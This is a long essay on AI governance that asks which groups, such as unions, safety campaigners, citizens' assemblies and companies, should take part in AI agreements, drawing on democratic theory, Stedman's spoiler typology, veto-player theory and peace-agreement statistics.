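A government can answer that the people affected have already elected representatives to decide for them. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, call those who decide on behalf of others "democratic agents" and hold that such agents must be authorised, either by election or by delegation from an elected body. By this standard, an elected president is authorised but a safety campaign is not, and a union has authority only from its own members. Neither the campaign nor the union therefore has a right to overrule the president in the public's name.

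That is a good reason to deny campaigners a veto, but not to refuse them a hearing. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and people in other countries have no vote even though American AI affects them too. Goodin argues that electorates based on territory made sense when people mostly dealt with their neighbours, but that distance is now a poor guide to who affects whom.

The argument that elections give governments enough authority also counts against involving companies. Erman and Furendal point out that companies represent only themselves when governments invite them into regulatory talks. If Trump's election gave him all the authority he needed, he didn't need a draft from Zuckerberg or from a union.

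Campaign groups are open to a similar complaint. Nobody outside them chose their leaders, and a group with an imposing name may speak for only a few dozen donors. Unions usually have a better claim because their members elect the leadership, although that gives them no mandate from workers who are not members. Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that people in the same social group may all want an end to discrimination and still disagree widely about policy. A spokesman can therefore misrepresent members of his own social group.

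Erman and Furendal describe two ways unelected groups can have a proper role. Governments can delegate a task to them, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Groups can also be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency without deciding anything for other people. Their example is AlgorithmWatch, which examines decisions that organisations make with algorithms. A group does not have to prove that it represents millions of people to read an auditor's report and publish its objections, but it must show much more clearly whom it speaks for if it wants a vote on the outcome.

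### The argument from knowledge

The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on numbers in the same way:

1. Rules work better when their authors know which harms and errors to guard against.
2. Outsiders notice harms and errors that insiders miss or have reason to ignore.
3. The authors learn about these more reliably if outsiders take part.
4. Therefore rules for frontier AI will be better if outsiders take part.

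Young argues that people in different social positions have different experience of how society works. When they share it, they can correct the bias of the dominant perspective and better predict what a policy will do. A hospital porter who has watched an AI system send patients to the wrong ward adds something useful, even if no other porter asked him to speak.

Outsiders may notice harms that insiders overlook in two situations, which need different remedies. In the first, insiders miss a harm because it falls on people they never meet. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) points out that everyone may value freedom from harassment while the majority overlooks a threat to it that mainly affects a marginalised group. Telling the insiders may be enough in this case. It is unlikely to be enough in the second, where they profit from what causes the harm,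 because a company that chooses the question can leave out the answers that would most reduce its profits. The paper cites interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial laboratories mostly ask the public for quick input on narrow questions and seldom involve it in choosing the problem.

Outsiders have biases too. A campaign that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as a developer has a reason to play it down. Even if outsiders are no more accurate than insiders, the argument holds as long as they make different mistakes, because each side can then catch some of the other's.

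The weakest premise in the argument from knowledge is that outsiders have to take part. An official can learn about harms by reading complaints, commissioning surveys or protecting employees who report problems. So the argument mainly justifies good ways of gathering information. It justifies giving outsiders a place in the negotiations if the people in charge would otherwise ignore what they hear, or if a proposal changes so fast that written comments arrive too late.

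Expertise is a further difficulty. Few unions could judge whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities, and discussing how to protect a model from theft in a large open meeting might help thieves. Developers also have what Erman and Furendal call "epistemic authority", meaning that others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI. But many questions about frontier AI are only partly technical. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but has no special authority to decide how many failures are acceptable or who should bear the consequences.

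Groups can also acquire expertise if someone pays for it. Cohen and Suzor say that a lack of technical skill and money often hinders civil society, and that firms which want more participation will probably have to invest heavily in the participants. Some safety critics already have the expertise because they have built or tested frontier models. The argument from knowledge is therefore strong for them on technical questions, where it is weak for most other groups.

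### Citizens' assemblies

An open invitation tends to attract people who have time and already know about the meeting. Young gives an example in *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), the Portuguese translation of her 2001 essay "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy". In the 1990s Oregon consulted widely on reforming its health programme for people on low incomes, but most participants were white, middle-class and healthy.

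A citizens' assembly avoids this by choosing its members by lot. The organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. They don't depend on donors or re-election. But nobody has authorised them to decide for others, so they need an elected body or a referendum to give their conclusions force. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters approved a constitutional change allowing this in 2018.

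Companies have organised some of the largest public deliberations on AI. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, describes Meta's Community Forums. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore considers this proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale, though she also calls the AI forums one-off pilots that measured sentiment. The number of participants does not show that Meta changed its products as a result.

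In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise with a clearer result. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a "constitution", a set of written principles for Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles and compared it with the version that followed the company's own. According to Landemore, the public's version gave less biased outputs in some areas. This modestly supports the argument from knowledge, since people outside the company improved on what its staff had written.

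Participants in the exercise proposed and voted on rules, but they did not spend days questioning witnesses, as members of a full citizens' assembly would. The public influenced the experiment but gained no right to be consulted again, and Anthropic kept control of what followed. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

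Landemore wants to go much further. Under her plan, the companies' models would first ask people all over the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. Online deliberation between people would then test the answers, followed by national assemblies and finally a global one. She admits that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared the answers of 25 models with those in the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's. She accepts this risk because she thinks slower methods alone may come too late. But the companies would run the consultation and summarise the answers, even though many of the questions would be about them. The later stages would correct this only if governments paid for them and committed to acting on the results.

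An assembly drawn by lot also cannot replace organised opponents. A group of 100 would probably not include a translator, even if translators were losing their work. The assembly disbands when it finishes, so nobody remains to check whether the government keeps its promises. It has no membership to call out on strike and no lawyers to bring a case. Its participants also depend on advocates to tell them what the organisers have left out.

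The question organisers put to an assembly matters as much as the random selection of its members. Young discusses a forum that the political scientist James Fishkin held during the 1996 American election campaign, in which citizens deliberated on national issues. In her view, the discussion stayed within the same limits on money and policy that Congress and the press took for granted. An assembly on how AI companies should test their models could be perfectly representative and still never consider whether the companies should build those models. A movement that wants to stop development would then have to raise that question from outside.

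### Contestation

Young wrote her essay as a dialogue between a deliberative democrat, who wants opponents to reason together until they agree, and an activist, who would rather protest outside the meeting. They agree that secret meetings are wrong, and that a public invitation is not enough if poor people cannot use it. They disagree about meetings whose limits the powerful have already set. In Young's example, a county welfare department invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory board that will have significant influence over how the county runs its programmes. The group declines because federal and state laws already determine who qualifies and how much money there is. The board could decide where to put a welfare office but could not open an extra one. The group prefers to pressure the state legislature.

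The deliberative democrat calls the group's refusal to sit on the board counterproductive, and it does have a drawback, since the board will still choose a site, perhaps a worse one. Young nevertheless concludes that those who think deliberation is the best method even under deep inequality have no satisfactory answer to the activist. By sitting on the board, the group would lend approval to limits it considers unjust and risk being co-opted.

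Young thought democracy needed both protest and discussion, although "the two kinds of activities cannot usually occur together" (quoted in Drake (2007), *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). Different organisations can divide the work, with some attending the meeting while others picket it. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended deliberation against Young's activist and challenged activism in return. People who never argue with their opponents lose a good chance of discovering that they are wrong. But Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, notes that much of the theory about the duty to persuade assumes highly favourable conditions. Critics have less reason to rely on persuasion alone when the companies they criticise write the rules.

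Cohen and Suzor apply a similar idea to AI companies. They call for contestability, which means that people outside a company can challenge its decisions and that someone has to respond. Unlike consultation, which usually comes before a decision, a challenge can come afterwards, when the harm has become visible. They say this requires that people can organise, that no single body holds all the power, and that outsiders have some information from sources other than the company. The accord does little to meet these conditions, since the companies hire the auditors and unions and campaigners have no right to a review.

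More ways to challenge decisions would also help developers with large legal departments, which could use them to delay a safety rule, probably more easily than a small campaign could obtain one. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. A short deadline for objections, or public money for groups that cannot afford lawyers, could reduce the advantage of wealth without removing it.

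Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, make a more ambitious claim for outsiders. They think competition is tempting governments to weaken their rules, and they borrow from game theory the idea that new players can shift a game out of a bad outcome. New players can do this only if they can change what the existing players stand to gain or lose. Two public consultations before the 2025 Paris summit drew more than 11,000 contributions, and the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign its declaration. A group that can organise voters, bring lawsuits or call strikes is more likely to change a government's calculation than thousands of separate comments are.

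### Two meanings of legitimacy

People who argue about inclusion often say that it makes a decision legitimate, which can mean two things. A decision is morally legitimate if those who made it had the right to do so and went about it properly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines sociological legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that others exercise it rightfully. The public can hold this belief about a popular government that treats a minority unjustly. An assembly can also follow an admirable procedure and reach a conclusion that most of the public rejects.

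The argument from fairness supports moral legitimacy. If people have a right to a say, a decision that denies it to them is defective even if nobody complains. Whether the public will accept a fairer decision more readily is a separate, empirical question. Abiri cites research on procedural justice finding that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities give reasons they can understand and treat them neutrally and respectfully. But people respond to how fairly they think they have been treated, so a skilful imitation of fairness may also win acceptance.

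The argument from knowledge is less directly about legitimacy in either sense. Better rules are worth having for their own sake, but they add to moral legitimacy only if the right to govern depends partly on governing well, and they don't guarantee acceptance. Abiri gives the example of social media, which let far more people publish and organise, yet still led the public to ask why a handful of firms should control what others could see. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on users' posts and gives reasons. In Abiri's view, such a board can make a company's use of its power more acceptable but cannot justify the company having that power. Even excellent auditors under the accord would have the same limitation.

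The argument that agreements fail when they leave people out is about whether an agreement will be accepted, not whether the excluded group deserved a seat. Translators who lose their work to AI may have a strong moral claim to a seat but little power to obstruct anyone, while a few legislators with a weak claim may be able to block a treaty.

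## How an excluded group can undermine an agreement

Scholars have studied how groups wreck agreements most closely in civil wars, where doing so kills the most people. In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda turned against a peace agreement and began a genocide in which more than 800,000 people died within three months. The political scientist Stephen Stedman called such groups "spoilers" in a 1997 article, and other writers have since applied the term to emigrant communities, governments and even peaceful opponents. The groups outside AI agreements mostly rely on votes, lawsuits and strikes, so only part of his analysis is relevant to them.

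### Spoilers in civil wars

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000), a later version of the article, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence against it. By this definition, a leader or party can be a spoiler only once at least two of the warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a peace process.

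Stedman sorts spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific aim, such as the redress of a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers. It may still make great sacrifices for that aim and refuse to bargain over it. A total spoiler wants all the power, and nothing will change its mind. A greedy spoiler falls between them, expanding its aims when they require little sacrifice or risk and reducing them when they require more.

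A spoiler can work from inside or outside an agreement. Insiders sign it and then fail to do what they promised. They usually act by stealth, because they want the process to continue as long as it helps them against their enemies. Outsiders, who were excluded from the negotiations or chose to stay away, tend to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates.

The states and international bodies that oversee a peace agreement can respond to a spoiler in three ways. Inducement gives the spoiler some of what it wants: protection if it is afraid, a larger share if it thinks the terms are unfair, or recognition if it wants others to accept its cause as just. Socialisation sets standards of behaviour, such as respect for election results, and uses persuasion, rewards and punishments to get the spoiler to meet them. Coercion uses threats or force. It includes threatening to withdraw peacekeepers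 and the "departing-train" strategy, in which the overseers announce that the process will go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins.

Stedman recommends giving limited spoilers what they demand, provided that the other parties can accept it. Greedy spoilers need long-term socialisation, because concessions alone encourage them to ask for more. Concessions to a total spoiler only make it stronger, so he recommends either defeating it by force or going ahead with the agreement without it. He developed these ideas using five cases from the 1990s.

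| Spoiler | Type | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique | Limited | Inducement and socialisation | It accepted defeat in an election and disarmed |
| UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola | Greedy | Inducement | It went back to war after losing an election in 1992, and about 300,000 people died |
| The State of Cambodia, the sitting government | Greedy | Inducement | Stedman counts this as a failure |
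| The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia | Total | Departing train | The peace process went ahead despite its resistance |
| The CDR, a Hutu extremist party in Rwanda | Total | Threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Genocide |

The results fit Stedman's advice, but he chose the cases, classified each spoiler and judged the outcomes himself, and he calls the findings provisional. Officials also have to identify a spoiler's type before they know the outcome. In Rwanda, observers disagreed about whether President Juvénal Habyarimana was stalling because he sided with the extremists or because he feared they would kill him.

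The negotiators in Rwanda had deliberately kept the CDR out. The rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front vetoed any role for it in the new government, partly because the CDR believed in ethnic superiority, while the United States and France wanted to include it. A seat might not have prevented the genocide, since a total spoiler could have used it to prepare for one. For Stedman, the agreement's major flaw was that it had no strategy for dealing with the CDR. The signatories hoped that a strong United Nations force would contain the extremists, but the UN sent a weaker one than they had agreed.

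### Objections to the word

Calling a group a spoiler assumes that the agreement was worth preserving. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, point out that peace processes are not always fair, and that the label can serve the group's enemies or the foreign governments that sponsor the talks. The group may see what a mediator calls sabotage as a reasonable attempt to change bad terms. Newman and Richmond treat spoiling as a matter of "tactics, not actors", because any party may obstruct at some stage.

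They also argue that a badly made agreement can create its own spoilers, because weaker groups are more likely to turn against a process that they think the stronger side has rigged. Roger Mac Ginty's chapter in their book describes how the political initiatives of 1972 to 1993 in Northern Ireland all left out groups with the power to make a settlement unworkable, and all failed. The British and Irish governments deliberately brought such groups into the talks of the 1990s, and violent opponents then failed to prevent a major accord. Mac Ginty credits this inclusion, along with penalties for violence and the absence of foreign sponsors and of easily sold resources, such as diamonds, that have paid for wars elsewhere. He also warns that giving so much attention to violent groups can lead to a worse peace.

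Newman and Richmond accept that some opponents of a peace settlement have no fair complaint, because they profit from the fighting and would resist any settlement. But they find that the most successful obstruction usually leads negotiators to include new interests in the process and seldom ends it. A group that obstructs an agreement may therefore want to be included in negotiating it.

### Lawful opponents

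Newman and Richmond suggest separating spoiling from ordinary politics by asking whether a group's strategy calls the whole framework of the peace into question. That test is too strict for AI policy, because in a democracy a party is entitled to promise to repeal an AI law, and a movement is entitled to campaign against any law that permits frontier AI. CoESPU (2020), an Italian-run training centre for peacekeeping police, objects to counting any non-violent conduct as spoiling, because even deliberately carrying out an agreement slowly is often just a way of doing politics. It is clearer to call only violent groups spoilers and to call the others opponents.

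Much of Stedman's advice on coercion would be improper here, because a government has no right to force a union or a campaign to give up lawful opposition. But it can lawfully adapt his "departing train" strategy, in which the process goes ahead with or without the holdouts. It can announce that it will legislate by a certain date and let reluctant groups decide whether to contribute. If the date is too early for them to read the draft, they will have good reason to call the process rigged.

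The total spoiler has no close equivalent either. No safety standard can satisfy a movement that wants to end frontier AI, but such a movement does not want to rule the country, and its aims may be less fixed than its slogans suggest. Scholars disagree about whether taking part in politics moderates radicals. It is still useful to ask what a group would settle for, and whether a concession would end its opposition or encourage it to demand more. One clause might satisfy a union that wants notice of dismissals. A company that asks for another exemption each time it receives one behaves like a greedy spoiler, though it breaks no law.

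The distinction between insiders and outsiders also applies to AI agreements. Newman and Richmond use the term "devious objectives" for the aims of parties that join peace talks to gain time, recognition or money, with no intention of compromising. A developer could likewise sign a voluntary accord to delay legislation, then hire a lenient auditor and convene its board committee as late as possible. This could damage a safety agreement more than a campaign by outsiders, because the developer controls the models and much of the information about them.

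### Veto players

An opponent's lawful power to obstruct depends partly on the constitution. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, distinguishes two kinds of veto player. Institutional veto players, such as the US president, House of Representatives and Senate, can block a change of policy under the constitution. Partisan veto players, such as the parties in a coalition government, can block one because of how politics works in practice. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their views are, the harder it is to move far from the status quo.

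Suppose that the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10 and that the present rules stand at 2. Each veto player will accept any change that brings the rules closer to its preferred level. The House prefers 5, so it will accept anything between 2 and 8. The Senate prefers 4 and will accept 2 to 6, while the president prefers 3 and will accept 2 to 4. All three can therefore agree only on a level between 2 and 4. Tsebelis calls this range of possible replacements the "winset" of the status quo. Whoever makes the proposal can choose a level within the range, so if the House drafts the bill, it will aim for a level close to 4.

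Now suppose that they pass a law at 4, and that the next president prefers 1. This president would welcome almost any loosening, but the Senate will accept no change because it already has exactly what it wants. Veto players who make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. For safety critics, every additional veto player is therefore a possible obstacle while there are few rules, but the same veto players protect a strict law once it exists.

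The example also shows that the effect of a new veto depends on who receives it. If a fourth player who prefers 1 joins the original three, no tightening is possible, because that player would rather keep the rules at 2. A safety critic who prefers 9 would not have this reason to block tightening, since even a level of 3 is an improvement on 2. The critic might still refuse, in the hope of a stricter law later or for fear that a weak one would reduce the pressure on the companies. Ganghof (2003) explains in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that all such theories assume people with a veto will use it against policies that harm their interests. Predicting what they will do requires knowing how they see those interests, including how long they are prepared to wait.

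President Trump was the only institutional veto player whose agreement the White House Accord needed. That made it quick to conclude, but a later president could abandon it just as quickly. Replacing it with a law would be harder. Even after the Democrats take the majority in January, Trump can veto a stricter bill, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him.

Unions and campaign groups are not veto players in this sense, so they have to persuade someone who is or find another route, such as the courts. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to be more important in countries with many veto players, because the legislature finds it harder to overrule them. A campaign that wins a court case about AI may therefore keep its victory longer in the United States than in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change the law.

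### Two-level games

An international agreement has to satisfy people at home as well as foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments at one level and with its own parties, legislators and interest groups at the other, and it can keep only the promises its constituents will ratify. In Putnam's account, ratification can be formal or informal, so a union that could stop a policy by striking has some of the power of a legislature that votes on it. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator of the 1970s, who recalled spending as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

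Putnam calls the range of agreements that a country would ratify its "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose that the United States Senate would ratify a treaty requiring up to six weeks of testing before a company releases a model, while another country's parliament insists on at least eight. No treaty could pass both legislatures. The negotiators may sign one anyway because they have misjudged opinion at home, and one country then fails to ratify it. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", because the government meant to keep its word but could not. Talking to opponents early makes this mistake less likely, even if the government concedes nothing to them. A government can also use strong opposition in negotiations by telling the other side that its legislature will accept no more.

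People outside the negotiations can help an agreement succeed as well as defeat it. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from controls by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out almost the whole package. Putnam argues that a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding, but could not have got it alone. In West Germany, that minority's allies included people in the trade unions. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil imports.

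Putnam admits that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit, but the same mechanism could operate with AI. American safety critics who cannot get compulsory testing through Congress would have a better chance if other countries demanded it in return for something American companies wanted. A government that ignored those critics because they had no votes in the legislature would overlook people who could help it ratify a treaty.

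### Ways to defeat an agreement on AI

An opponent excluded from the negotiations can still defeat the agreement, but only if it has some specific form of power. Few groups have more than one or two such forms.

| Method | What the group needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing ratification | Enough votes in a body that has to approve the agreement; 34 of 100 senators can block an American treaty | Voluntary accords need no ratification |
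| Repealing it | Control of the offices that can undo it: the presidency alone for many executive agreements, but usually both houses of Congress and the president for an American statute | The group has to win elections, and may have to wait years |
| Suing | Money for lawyers, a legal right on which to base the claim and usually an injury that a court will recognise | Courts can do little about a promise that was never legally binding |
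| Striking | Members who will give up their pay and whom the employer cannot quickly replace | Most workers whom AI affects do not build or run it |
| Blocking construction | Influence over whoever grants land, permits, power or water, or enough people to obstruct a site | The company may build in another place |
| Moving development elsewhere | Models, skilled staff, computing equipment and a country willing to host them | Few groups except developers and governments can do it |
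| Violence | A few people with the means and the will | It can provoke repression and lose the group its supporters |

An excluded party can undo more of an agreement by winning an election than by most other methods, if it can wait that long. Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 without a vote in Congress. If one president signed an AI accord, a later one could withdraw just as easily, so its negotiators have reason to consult the opposition beyond any immediate need for its votes.

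Some of these methods would damage the AI industry without undermining an agreement on safety. Residents who block a data centre may slow down a developer, but the developer is still obliged to test its models. Blocking the data centre does undermine an agreement that depends on building it, such as a deal in which a town accepts the centre in return for school funding. A strike against an employer that is replacing staff with AI could also leave a treaty on model testing unaffected. Officials need to ask which promise an excluded group could make impossible to keep before they conclude that the group is dangerous.

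The most direct threat to an agreement that restrains developers is that development moves somewhere the agreement doesn't apply. Unions and safety critics cannot cause this, but a developer can relocate if another government offers it electricity and fewer rules, and a government that stays out of a treaty can build up its own developers. The case for including companies and powerful states is therefore stronger on grounds of risk than of fairness. A negotiator who includes only those who could wreck the agreement will end up with many of the same participants as the White House lunch.

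Violence requires less support than other ways of undermining an agreement. A handful of people could still be willing to attack a laboratory even if the agreement satisfied nearly everyone else, and admitting a peaceful campaign to the talks would not necessarily influence them. An attack would not repeal a law, but the official reaction may do further damage. In a chapter of Newman and Richmond's book, Ekaterina Stepanova argues that rigid counter-terrorist measures are almost as likely to obstruct a peace process as the attacks are. A government that treated every opponent of AI as a suspect after an attack could lose the cooperation of critics who had wanted to negotiate.

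### The cost of adding a party

Including a group reduces the risk it poses, but another participant takes up time, may leak confidential material and will want something in return for its support. Admitting it can also drive another participant away. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, for example, might have left if the mediators had insisted on admitting the CDR.

International agreements face a related trade-off between how many parties they cover and how much they require of each. If every member has to accept the same terms, the least willing member limits what the rest can agree on. In a 1998 article on how multilateral organisations develop, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that it can be better to start with a few committed states and admit others later, when their preferences have moved closer to those of the founders.

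Suppose three developers are willing to delay each new model for outside testing by at most twelve, eight and two weeks respectively. A rule that all three would accept can require only two weeks each, or six in total. If the third developer stays out, the other two can accept eight weeks each, or sixteen in total. The agreement that covers all three therefore produces much less testing.

Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that this trade-off depends on everyone having to accept the same terms. If three developers can commit to different delays, they can promise twelve, eight and two weeks of testing, for a total of 22. The third developer adds two weeks without reducing what the others do. The European Union's code of practice already allows something similar, since xAI could sign a single chapter.

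Setting different terms for each party is harder when the parties compete. The most cautious developer may be willing to wait twelve weeks only if its rivals wait nearly as long, because otherwise they will take its customers. Its offer then depends on what the reluctant developer does, and the trade-off between breadth and depth may return. Gilligan's solution works best where one party can have lighter duties without making heavier ones too costly for another.

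Unions and safety critics fit this analysis less easily, because they would not promise to test any models. They would usually ask more of the companies, so including them could make an agreement deeper as well as broader, but the companies might then refuse to sign. For local communities, an agreement could let each town decide whether to accept a data centre, which would give opponents in one town what they want without imposing their decision on the next. A local exemption would not help people who fear that a frontier model could kill everyone, because the danger would extend to towns that had refused it.

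### A worked example

Including a group can make a lasting agreement more likely even when it makes an agreement harder to reach. To take invented numbers, suppose negotiators have a 0.8 chance of reaching an agreement without the group. The group would then work to defeat it, so the agreement would have a 0.5 chance of surviving. The chance of a lasting agreement is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. With the group in the talks, the chance of reaching an agreement falls to 0.6, but an agreement that the group supports has a 0.8 chance of surviving. The chance of a lasting agreement is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

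Inclusion looks better so far, but the group will want concessions, and these may make the agreement less valuable to the negotiators. Call the value of the original agreement 1 and the value left after the concessions *v*. Inclusion is still better if 0.48 × *v* is greater than 0.40, so the negotiators should include the group only if the concessions leave more than about 83 per cent of the agreement's value. A union's demand for three months' notice of dismissals might easily meet that condition, but a demand to exempt the most powerful models from testing would not.

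The result depends on how much harm the excluded group can do. If the agreement has a 0.7 chance of surviving without the group's support, instead of 0.5, exclusion gives 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. That is more than 0.48, so exclusion is the better option even if the group asks for nothing. The two options are equal when the chance of survival without the group's support is 0.6. A group therefore has a reason to exaggerate its power to obstruct, and negotiators who dislike it have a reason to underestimate that power.

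The calculation also assumes that an agreement which collapses is worth nothing, but a testing rule that lasts for two years may still catch a dangerous model. If a collapsed agreement keeps 30 per cent of its value, exclusion is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.52, which is slightly more than inclusion at 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.516, even before any concessions. If frontier AI is likely to become much more dangerous soon, quick and fragile rules may be better than durable ones that arrive too late. Concessions do not always reduce the value of an agreement, however, and *v* can rise above 1 if a group points out a real fault.

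A group can also be included without getting a seat with a veto. Suppose that it receives drafts in time to comment, and the drafters have to explain which of its proposals they reject. The chance of reaching an agreement might then be 0.75, and the chance that the agreement survives 0.65, so the chance of both would be about 0.49. That is slightly better than with full inclusion, and the drafters may have to concede less.

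Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI agreements, although statistical studies of excluded rebel groups provide some evidence about whether agreements survive in civil wars. Even with good estimates, people would disagree about *v*. A limit on dismissals might make an accord less valuable to a developer but twice as valuable to its employees. When the companies write the accord, they also decide whose *v* to use.

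## What peace agreements show about inclusion

The worked example used invented probabilities, but researchers have measured something close to them in civil wars. They can read a peace agreement to see who had a part in it, then count the years until the parties fight again. Nobody can do this for AI yet, because governments and companies have made few agreements and most are recent.

### Civil society in 83 agreements

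Nilsson (2012), in *Anchoring the Peace*, was the first to test statistically whether peace lasts longer when civil society has a part in the agreement. She studied 83 agreements from 40 civil wars, which governments signed with one or more rebel groups between 1989 and 2004.

According to a summary of the study published by Conciliation Resources, Nilsson classified an agreement as including civil society if its text showed that such groups had helped to draft it or gave them a role in the peace process that followed. Of the 83 agreements, 28 met this test. Nilsson considered peace to have lasted until fighting between the signatories caused more than 25 battle deaths in a year.

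When an agreement included civil society, the risk that peace would break down between the signatories was 64 per cent lower. Including civil society still made a significant difference after Nilsson allowed for economic development and the length and intensity of the war.

The practical effect of a 64 per cent fall in risk depends on how high the risk was to begin with. Suppose that, without civil society included, 10 per cent of the agreements still holding break down each year. About 59 per cent would survive five years (0.9⁵). With civil society included, the yearly risk would be 3.6 per cent, and about 83 per cent would survive.

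The 10 per cent annual risk is an assumption and may be too high. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, cites an estimate that 40 per cent of countries emerging from civil war are likely to return to it within a decade, or about 5 per cent a year. Cutting that risk by 64 per cent would raise the chance that peace lasts five years from about 77 to about 91 per cent, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 24.

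Nilsson's classification is also coarse, because a union federation that negotiated for months counts the same as one that the agreement only invites to take part later. Political parties were involved in 22 of the 28 agreements, so only six, including the 1996 Mindanao agreement in the Philippines, involved civil society without parties. Six cases are too few to show what civil society achieves by itself. Nilsson found that peace was more likely to last when civil society and parties both took part, so a government that invites charities but not the opposition should not expect the full benefit.

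### Rebel groups left outside

In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) studied what happens when a peace agreement leaves out a rebel group. Several scholars thought an agreement had to include every warring party, because those left out would keep fighting and draw the others back into war. Nobody had tested this statistically. Nilsson examined 82 agreements in 40 conflicts and measured peace both between the signatories alone and among all the parties that had been at war.

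The two measures can give very different results. In 1991 the Colombian government made peace with a guerrilla group called the EPL, while two others, the FARC and the ELN, fought on. Peace lasted 13 years if measured only between the signatories, but failed immediately if measured across the whole conflict.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in the risk of fighting | Statistically significant? |
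|---|---|---|
| Signatories fighting each other, when the agreement leaves out a rebel group | 25% lower | No |
| Any of the warring parties fighting, when the agreement leaves out a rebel group | 84% higher | Yes |
| A rebel group that did not sign, compared with one that did | About twice as high | Yes |
| Signatories fighting each other, while a group left out is fighting the government | About 5% higher | No |

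Nilsson argues that the signatories had already allowed for attacks by the outsiders. A government that makes peace with one rebel army while another is still fighting expects those attacks, and signs only if the agreement is worth having anyway. The attacks therefore give it no new reason to break the agreement. In the Philippines, for example, the government and the Moro National Liberation Front kept their 1996 agreement although two other armed groups continued to fight.

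The lack of a significant effect on the signatories is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they went back to fighting each other only 29 times in the data. By a rough calculation from Nilsson's published figures, the margin of error for their risk of renewed fighting when an agreement leaves out a group runs from about 60 per cent lower to nearly 40 per cent higher. For periods when outsiders were fighting, the margin includes a doubling of the risk. Any harm to the signatories' peace was too small or too irregular to detect in these data, but there may have been some. The 84 per cent increase is also not entirely secure, because it lost its statistical significance when Nilsson measured the number of warring parties differently.

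The findings of 2008 and 2012 are compatible because they concern different groups. One suggests that signatories keep the peace even when a rebel army is left out, and the other that they keep it better when groups such as churches and unions are included. Both can be true of the same agreement. The signatories have already taken into account the threat from an army outside the agreement, while a church or union inside it may give them something they would otherwise lack, such as public support or witnesses who will complain if one side cheats.

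This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. Nilsson's account of rebel groups comes from bargaining theory, which treats the parties to a war as strategists who anticipate each other's moves. *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* (Nilsson, 2026), a review of the research, still lists fitting civil society into such models as future work.

### Presence, influence and commissions

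In *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, Wanis-St. John and Kew (2008) sorted 25 negotiations by the role civil society played. A "high" role meant a seat at the table, a "moderate" one clear influence on the negotiators without a seat, and a "low" one little or no access. In a "cold" peace, the fighting had stopped but could easily start again.

| Role of civil society | Negotiations | Sustained peace | Cold peace | Return to war |
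|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

This striking pattern comes from a small sample that the researchers chose themselves, partly to get a balance of outcomes. They did not adjust for differences between the wars and made no claim about causes. The ratings are also open to dispute. Wanis-St. John and Kew rate civil society's role as low in all three of the Burundi negotiations they studied, while Conciliation Resources lists Burundi among the countries where an agreement included civil society.

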